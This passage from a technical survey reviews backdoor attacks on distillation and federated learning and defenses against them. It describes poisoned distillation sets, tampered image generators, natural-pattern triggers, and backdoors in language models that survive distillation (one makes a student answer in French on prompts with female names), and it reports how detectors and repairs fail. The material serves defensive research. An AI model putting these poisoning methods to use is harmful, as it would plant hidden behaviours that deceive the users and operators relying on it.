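Collecting real images avoids the synthesis problem, but an attacker may have tampered with the collection. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the teacher has no backdoor. The attacker contributes images to the distillation set that look like one class to a person but that the teacher already misclassifies as the target class. Each image also carries the trigger. The student learns to copy the teacher's wrong answers on these images, and so learns to associate the trigger they share with the target class.

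On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues altered images of deer and made "frog" the target. They counted the attack as successful when the student saw an ordinary deer photograph with the trigger and labeled it a frog, which is a narrower test than adding the trigger to every class. They tried 11 ways of altering the images. When the student learned from the teacher's outputs alone, as it would on unlabeled data, six of the methods gave an ASR of at least 92%, with clean accuracy as high as without the attack or higher. The other five gave ASRs from 6% to 83%. A student distilled on clean images had an ASR of 3%.

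The simpler attack of putting the trigger on ordinary images with a false label did not have this effect. Its ASR fell almost to zero as the student's training came to rely on the teacher alone, because the clean teacher classified the triggered images correctly.

In the main tests, the attacker altered all 5,000 deer photographs in the training set. Altering 500 of them, 1% of the whole dataset, still gave an ASR of about 75%. Ma and colleagues also cut the student from 11.2 million parameters to 3 million, and the ASR stayed at 99% or more.

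The experiments used one teacher, whereas a federated server may average ten, so the altered images would have to mislead most of the local models. That may not be hard, since the local models all start from the same global model and probably share many of its mistakes. FedRAD's median would give no protection in that case, because the honest teachers would give the same wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues suggest three defenses but test none of them:

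- rejecting images whose predicted class changes after a small transformation;
- looking for groups of similar images that the teacher keeps assigning to an unrelated class;
- searching the images for a repeated pattern.

An operator could also sort the images by the teacher's label and look at a sample from each class. If 500 of the about 5,500 images labeled as frogs are altered deer, 50 random pictures from that class would include four or five deer, each with the same white square in the corner. The sample would also include the teacher's ordinary mistakes, and a less visible trigger would be easier to miss.

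### Generated data and a backdoor without malicious clients

A server can instead generate the images with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, assumed an attacker who interferes once with the server's queries, so that some of the generated images carry a trigger and a false label. The server trains the starting model on these images and reuses them in every round to distill the clients' models. As a result, every client receives a backdoored model even though all the clients are honest.

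With 100 clients and evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, the ASR was 96.4%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary attack by malicious clients. With ten clients who all took part in every round, it was 93.8%, compared with 40.6%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Defenses that look for unusual local models can't detect the backdoor, because all the models contain it.

*Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) proposes capping activations in the global model, because triggers tend to make them unusually large. Suppose a neuron adds its activation directly to the "bird" logit. On ordinary images the activation stays between 0 and 3, but the trigger raises it to 20. If the "dog" logit is 5, the model classifies a dog image with the trigger as a bird. With a cap of 3, the model classifies that image as a dog again, and its results on ordinary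 images don't change.

After each round, the server tunes the caps *Z* on the synthetic images by minimizing

$$H(Z) = \sum_{x,\,c}\Big[\bar{G}_c(x; Z) - G_c(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \|z_l\|_2$$

Here $G_c(x)$ is the global model's logit for class *c*, $\bar{G}_c$ is the same logit with the caps in place, and $z_l$ holds the caps for layer *l*. The first term keeps the capped model's logits close to the original ones, and the second lowers the caps. The server raises λ while accuracy on the synthetic images stays high enough and lowers it when accuracy drops too far. It does not change the model's parameters, and it keeps the caps secret until training ends so that malicious clients cannot adapt to them.

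By comparing logits, the server doesn't have to rely on false labels. But the model's answers on the triggered images are backdoored too, and the first term favors keeping those answers, so only the pressure toward lower caps works against them.

Bi and Li tested two sources of backdoors. The last column shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the caps cost.

| Source of the backdoor | Task and client data | ASR, no defense | ASR with caps | Accuracy lost |
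|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, even | 92.7% | 4.7% | 3.1 |
| Generated images | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, α = 0.1 | 90.4% | 19.2% | 0.2 |
| Generated images | CIFAR-10, 100 clients, α = 0.1 | 92.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 |
| Generated images | CIFAR-100, 10 clients, α = 0.1 | 81.6% | 2.5% | 4.6 |
| Two malicious clients, pixel patch | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, even | 96.5% | 29.3% | 3.5 |
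| Two malicious clients, blended pattern | CIFAR-10, 10 clients, even | 90.0% | 41.3% | 6.8 |

Against poisoned generated images, the caps did far better than the seven other defenses tested, none of which brought the ASR below 43%. After an attack by malicious clients, the caps still left an ASR of 22% to 41%, so the backdoor works on many images even though Bi and Li present the caps as protection against both kinds of attack.

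The operator could have caught this particular poisoning by looking at the images. The server generated 1,000 images per class. The attacker added the trigger to a fifth of the images in every class except the target class, then relabeled those images as the target. The target class therefore held 2,800 images, 1,800 of which came from other classes.

That check fails when the labels are correct. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, tampered with image generators so that they produced correct pictures of the target class that all contained a faint trigger. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The attack success rate ranged from 63% to nearly 100% across five triggers, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the generated images. With a tampered version of Stable Diffusion and ten ImageNet classes, the attack success rate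 was 64% for one trigger and 47% for another.

Lu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers, not federated ones, but their finding is relevant to any server that trains on the output of a downloaded generator. CLIP-Fed trains its global model on generated images labeled from their prompts. SD-CSFL is less exposed because it uses its images only to score clients.

### Clean images that leave the backdoor in place

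Clean, relevant images do not guarantee a clean model either. In Fang and Chen's test, distillation on images from the task failed to remove the backdoor, probably because the student started from parameters that malicious clients had helped to set. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that also passes to students with a different architecture, which cannot copy the teacher's parameters.

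The backdoor comes from the teacher model. The attacker picks a pattern that many ordinary images already contain and trains the teacher to link it to the target class. The teacher then also links clean images with that pattern to the target class, and the student learns to do the same. An artificial trigger does not transfer this way because it never appears in clean images.

Lee and colleagues distilled ImageNet classifiers on clean images. Four conventional triggers had an ASR of at least 96% in the teachers but at most 1% in the students. Backdoors built on natural patterns kept an ASR of 95% to 99% in the students, whose accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than without an attack. One version of the attack sets a small image patch to the chosen pattern, and the other changes the image's coarse structure.

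They also varied the distillation data. The ASR stayed at 95% or higher with everyday photographs from another dataset and with computer-generated scenes, although the students trained on the scenes were only about 15% accurate. With images from 50 of the 1,000 classes, the ASR was at least 95% if the target class was among them and zero if it was not. Leaving out the target class is not a workable defense because the operator does not know which class it is, and the student could not learn a class it never saw.

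The attacker in these experiments trained the whole teacher. In federated learning, a malicious client trains only its own local model, and honest clients hold correctly labeled images with the same natural pattern, so their training would work against the backdoor. If the server distills from the separate local models, the honest models' predictions on those images would also conflict with the malicious ones'. Lee and colleagues did not test a federated setting, so their 95% should not be read as a prediction for one.

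Most backdoors in language models do not survive distillation, according to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), but those whose triggers are made of words common in the distillation texts do. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a backdoored teacher to generate text unrelated to the backdoor, then trained a student on it. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, though reading the text would not have revealed the backdoor.

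An operator may also borrow a teacher from outside the federation, as CLIP-Fed does. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built teachers that classify triggered images correctly and pass backdoor detection, but whose students acquire a working backdoor when trained on clean images. They advise always testing the student, even if the teacher has passed detection.

### Checking the source and the contents

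Keeping records is the easiest protection. If the operator keeps the exact files, with their source and date, and compares them with the publisher's checksums, it can detect later tampering but not poison in the original release. For generated data, the operator should also log every query as the foundation model received it, because the attack that Li and colleagues describe would leave its instructions in that log.

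A less predictable dataset makes the attack harder. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* points out that users tend to distill on popular public datasets, which an attacker can anticipate. But keeping the dataset secret does not always prevent the attack, which could still succeed when the attacker knew only the general subject of the texts.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared people with automated filters at picking clean images from a poisoned dataset. When the attacker had changed labels, people did much better than the filters but still missed many poisoned images. When the attacker had changed only the images, people did about as well as random selection. An operator should therefore inspect a sample from every class, but cannot rely on inspection against tampered generators like those of Lu and colleagues.

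Combining two generators would halve the share of poisoned images if only one is compromised, but this may not be enough. When Lu and colleagues poisoned real training images directly and halved the share from 5% to 2.5%, four of the five triggers still had an ASR above 90%.

Another option is to filter the substitute data automatically. Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift splits a labeled dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, then keeps the part that looks clean. In their tests, it selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. Because it needs labels, it can be applied to generated images, which are labeled by their prompts, but not to unlabeled public images. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a filter that learns from a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, but an operator who has never seen the trigger would have no poisoned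 examples.

### Where a clean validation set fails too

Real clean images would have prevented most of the backdoor transfer that Hong and colleagues measured. But an operator who gathers validation images from public sources may collect poisoned ones too, and a few can be enough to defeat a defense. When Zeng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 1,000 clean traffic-sign images, it reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 18.8%. When 30 of the images were poisoned, it reduced the ASR only to 62.7%. With I-BAU, another repair method, eight poisoned images raised the ASR after repair from 12.6% to 81.8%. A detector given 100 clean images caught almost all the poisoned ones, but it caught only 3% when its set included one poisoned image.

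Verified clean images do not solve the remaining cases either. Lu and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse on classifiers trained with their tampered generator. No amount of pruning gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the models.

Lee and colleagues gave several repairs 1% of ImageNet, more than 12,000 clean images. On the larger of two networks, the backdoor in the images' coarse structure kept an ASR of at least 99.8% after every repair. OTBR, which removed every backdoor in its original tests, left an ASR above 90% for all the attacks in this comparison, including an ordinary pixel patch. Channel Lipschitz pruning, which uses no data, eliminated the small-patch version of the natural-pattern backdoor but not the coarse-structure version. On the smaller network, fine-tuning on clean images reduced the coarse-structure backdoor's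 ASR to 3% but lowered accuracy by 13 points.

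## Judging the cleaned model without clean data

A server that has repaired its global model must decide whether to release it without knowing its attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger and measuring accuracy requires labeled examples, and the server has neither. It must also choose the defense's settings without these figures, such as the confidence threshold for FilterFL, the cutoff for channel Lipschitz pruning or the stopping point for distillation. The published values for such settings come from researchers who could measure both figures.

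Choosing by accuracy alone sometimes works. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned federated models on clean examples for 100 passes and looked for the best point to stop, testing three defenses with one, two, four and eight malicious clients. In all 12 cases, the pass with the highest clean accuracy had an ASR below 50%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the same pass as one who also knew the ASR. Applied to FilterFL's threshold on very uneven data, the same rule would have picked the setting with the highest ASR. Fine-tuning on clean data restores accuracy and overwrites the backdoor at the same time, whereas a looser filter gains accuracy by admitting more clients, including malicious ones.

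Sometimes an operator can combine several settings instead of choosing one. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes a search that recovers a range of possible triggers rather than a single trigger. The best value of one of its parameters depends on the strength of the attack, and a wrong value can produce a range too narrow to include the real trigger. Combining searches with several values gave a robust defense without tuning, though not always a better one than a single search. This doesn't help with pruning, because combining several cutoffs has the same effect as using the lowest, which removes every channel the others remove.

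### Comparing the old and the cleaned model

The server can run both models on unlabeled inputs and count how often their answers differ. This count limits how much accuracy the repair can have cost. The cleaned model can be wrong where the old one was right only on inputs where the two disagree, so

$$A_{old} - A_{new} \le D$$

where *A* is each model's accuracy on these inputs and *D* is the share of inputs on which they differ. If the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 photographs, the repair cost at most six percentage points. It may have cost nothing, since the cleaned model may be the correct one in some of the 600 cases.

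The limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested. When Pang and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 model using images of street signs, the student was trained to match the original model on the signs but lost ten percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A server that checked agreement on those same signs would probably have found little wrong. It should at least test on images it didn't use in the repair, and images from the task itself make a much better check.

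Agreement does not measure whether a repair removed the backdoor. A repair that changes no parameters scores 100%, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely without changing predictions on ordinary inputs.

### Searching for the trigger again

The server can check for the backdoor by running trigger inversion on the cleaned model and seeing whether any class still has an abnormally small trigger. If one does, that is a good reason not to release the model. A search that finds none is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, particularly if the repair relied on an earlier search. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovers usually differs significantly from the real one. The repair may have taught the model to ignore the recovered pattern, so a second search could find nothing while the attacker's pattern still works.

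Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, describe two other ways that such searches fail. If the attacker poisoned only a little data, the trigger's signal may be too weak to stand out. A class with strong natural features can also look like a target class when there is no backdoor. They demonstrated the second problem on language models that classify reviews as positive or negative, where a simple search ranked words such as "Effective" and "adept" above the real trigger, and it raised a false alarm on all ten clean models. A half-removed backdoor may resemble a weakly planted one, so the search may be least reliable just after an incomplete repair.

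Some triggers escape detection even at full strength. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on backdoored image classifiers. The detectors flagged models with a simple patch backdoor but missed those attacked with Narcissus, which leaves the training labels correct.

### Rehearsing with a planted backdoor

The server can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model. It then runs the defense on the copy and measures the trigger's attack success rate.

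Li, Yang and colleagues used such a rehearsal to choose their detector's settings. They fine-tuned ten copies of the suspect model on clean examples, planted a backdoor with a meaningless trigger in ten more, and chose the setting that caught the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the models. With these settings, the version that searches over actual words caught 38 of 40 backdoored models on a seven-class task and 77 of 80 on a two-class task, with one false alarm among 20 clean models.

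This detector still needed 50 clean examples. A federated server would have to use substitute data labeled by the global model, which the experiments do not cover. The rehearsal also tests only the kind of backdoor that the server's operator anticipates. The detector caught none of the ten models that an attacker had backdoored to classify reviews as positive when they contained the trigger "fabulous magnificent". That attack was less precise, however, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median ASR of 42%.

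A backdoor that the server plants as a test may also be easier to remove than the real one. Fenaux and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one of 20 clients. When the client enlarged its updates so that the backdoor would survive, the ASR after fine-tuning was 87%. A server that tested fine-tuning on the ordinary backdoor would have approved it, even though it failed against the stronger one.

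Some evidence suggests that a defense does not need the real trigger for calibration. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests a repair for LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that customize a language model. The attacker had planted three triggers. The repair cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.4% to zero whether it was calibrated on the real triggers, six unrelated symbols or six polite phrases. Adapters are much smaller than the models they modify, so the result may not hold for a global model that has learned a backdoor over hundreds of rounds.

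### Asking the clients

The clients have labeled data from the task, which the server lacks. Each can test the old and cleaned models on its own examples and report the difference in performance, much as clients vote on the global model in BaFFLe.

Malicious clients have a reason to get a good repair rejected. Suppose that 90 honest clients each report a loss of four points and ten malicious ones each report a loss of 100. The mean loss is 13.6 points, which could lead the operator to discard the repair, while the median is still four. Under secure aggregation, the server can compute only the mean. If each client also had to prove that its report was within a plausible range, a false report could shift the mean only by a limited amount.

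Honest clients cannot measure the ASR either, since they have no triggered examples. They could search the cleaned model for triggers with their own images, as clients do during training in *FLIP*. The search would then use real data but would still have its other weaknesses. After training, the model in *FLIP* also rejects inputs that it classifies with low confidence, because the clients' training lowers its confidence on triggered images.

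### What published tests leave out

Since an operator can check so little, the choice of defense depends heavily on published results. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Few reported the running time, and most did not discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor.

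Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments. They kept each defense's default settings because most papers found their settings by experiment and gave no clear rule for choosing them on a new task. The results varied widely between datasets. Meta-Sift was the only defense that worked on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 66% to 80% and an ASR of at most 1%. On CIFAR-100, the same default settings left an accuracy of about 12%, even without an attack. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have helped several defenses, but an operator without clean data cannot tune them.

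A single published ASR can also be due to chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied considerably for more than half of them. The experiments used centrally trained models, and the review treats a clean holdout dataset as a standard assumption, so the results are probably optimistic for a federated server without one.

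Averages can also hide failures. Neural Cleanse had an average ASR of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Wehbi and colleagues, but its ASR exceeded 36% against a single trigger when 40% of the clients were malicious.

### BackFed: common conditions for every defense

Dao and colleagues built their BackFed benchmark because federated experiments differ in so many ways. They also found errors in published code. One attack gave its poisoned inputs values that real images cannot have, and it became much weaker once they corrected this. Another attack's code miscalculated distances in DeepSight, which made that detector look worse than it is.

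In Dao and colleagues' tests, the attack starts from a converged model and lasts 300 rounds, with 10% of the clients malicious. The table shows how four detectors handled the fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, had an advantage because the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates in each round.

| Defense | Malicious updates caught | Share of flagged updates that were malicious | ASR |
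|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 58.2% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |

Three of the four detectors made the attack more successful. They excluded mostly honest clients, which gave the remaining malicious ones more weight.

BackdoorIndicator did better against other attacks. It lowered the ASR of one optimized trigger from 96.9% to 17.2%, the best result of any detector, and caught 93.5% of the malicious updates. But only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of updates are malicious on average, so flagging every update would be about as precise. On handwritten characters, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of the updates in rounds without any attacker, and accuracy was 61.3%, against 74.8% for plain averaging.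 A filter that rejects nearly every update keeps backdoors out mainly by stopping the model from learning. These results support the criticism of BackdoorIndicator in the Coward paper, and they come from Dao and colleagues, who have no competing detector to promote.

DeepSight's results depended on the dataset. With the same kind of trigger, it caught 10.4% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on the handwritten characters.

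The other optimized trigger, which also exploits features that honest training produces, had an ASR of 100% under every detector, even though Multi-Krum removed 82% of the malicious updates. A low ASR could also be misleading. A method that reverses suspicious parameter changes had an ASR of 0.2% against the fixed pattern on handwritten characters, but a model trained with that method was only 27.9% accurate when there was no attack.

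### An attacker who sees everything

The attackers in BackFed do not know which defense the server uses. Fenaux and colleagues instead assume an attacker that knows the defense, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. Real attackers are unlikely to know this much, but a defense that stops this attacker should also stop weaker ones.

They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one:

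$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{honest}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{malicious}]\,\big\|_2$$

A filter or a robust average stops attacks with a large δ because they stand out, while a repair such as fine-tuning removes backdoors with a small δ because they change the model only slightly. Suppose a filter stops everything above 4 and a repair removes everything below 3. An attacker can then succeed with a δ of 3.5. A stronger repair that removes everything below 5 would close this gap. Using two filters and no repair, or two repairs and no filter, would still leave a gap.

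Fenaux and colleagues tested seven existing defenses on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. They counted a defense as successful if it kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 50%. One or two malicious clients broke six of the defenses, and four broke the seventh. The researchers then added fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images to several of the filters. The last two columns give the result at the breaking point, or with eight malicious clients if the defense held.

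| Filter or robust average | Clients needed to break it alone | Clients needed with fine-tuning added | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on update size | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations only partly stopped the attack, since the trigger still worked on about a third of images. Clean accuracy was also five to ten points lower than without a defense. Against four published attacks, also with eight malicious clients, Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning had an ASR of 3% to 4%. The informed attacker raised it to 35.5%, so a test without such an attacker can understate the ASR by a factor of about ten.

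The three combinations also held up on uneven data (α = 0.5) and on handwritten digits, though a better attack might still beat them. The fine-tuning set is 20 times the size of FLTrust's root dataset but slightly smaller than one client's share of the data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that it could come from a trusted client, volunteers or public data, but they took it from the task's own dataset. They did not test whether a repair with substitute data could close the gap as well.

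### The defenses side by side

Results for the same defense can vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 with pixel triggers, the attack success rate against FLAME was 3.6% in CLIP-Fed, 67.9% in SCRUB-FL, 84.2% in BackFed and 93.8% in FilterFL by Yang and colleagues. The setups differed in the number of malicious clients, the data split and the length of training.

The table below gives each defense's results from its own developers' tests. Figures show the change on CIFAR-10 from no defense to the defense, except that RKD's limits cover three datasets. "Clean-data rivals" are defenses that use clean examples, which the developers ran for comparison. A dash marks a blank entry.

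| Defense | Data claimed | Data used | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean-data rivals | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFL | None | None | 92.8% → 2.5% | 84.9% → 85.5% | None | No |
| FedGame | Images from any task | 5,000 street signs | 99.9% → 12.0% | 75.4% → 73.6% | FLTrust | Yes, but not against the trigger search |
| RKD | Unlabeled images | 8,000 images held out from the task | Below 17% | Above 80% | – | No |
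| CLIP-Fed | No client images | Generated, labeled images and CLIP | 96.1% → 2.8% | 78.9% → 81.5% | FLTrust | – |
| SCRUB-FL | No large clean set | 500 labeled test images and client-trained generators | 98.4% → 4.0% | 81.7% → 77.9% | FLTrust, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse | No |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | None | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% | Fine-tuning | – |
| Clean and Compact | None | 5,120 images synthesized from the model | 99.4% → 2.2% | 93.7% → 91.8% | – | Yes |
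| Distillation into a partly erased copy | Unlabeled images | 2,500 unlabeled images from the task | 97.2% → 3.7% | 92.7% → 91.6% | Fine-Pruning | – |
| FLAME with fine-tuning | Small clean set | 2,000 clean images | 100% → 13.7% | 84.6% → 74.9% | Uses clean data itself | Yes, with full information |

The last row has a higher ASR than most of the others, but its method was also tested against the hardest attacker. Channel Lipschitz pruning, Clean and Compact, and the distillation method cleaned models that a single party had trained, which explains much of their higher accuracy. The differences between rows therefore do not measure how much clean data helps.

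Comparisons within a row are fairer because the defenses faced the same attack. FedGame, CLIP-Fed and SCRUB-FL all beat FLTrust by a wide margin. But in each case, researchers proposing a new defense ran FLTrust, and they had less reason to tune it than their own method. The results show that clean data does not guarantee a good defense, but not how well the best defense with clean data would have done.

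The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the method the same and change the data. Replacing task images with street signs made almost no difference to FedGame but clearly weakened distillation into a partly erased copy, so the effect of lacking task data depends on how the defense uses its data. Neither experiment included an attacker who knew which substitute images the server would use.
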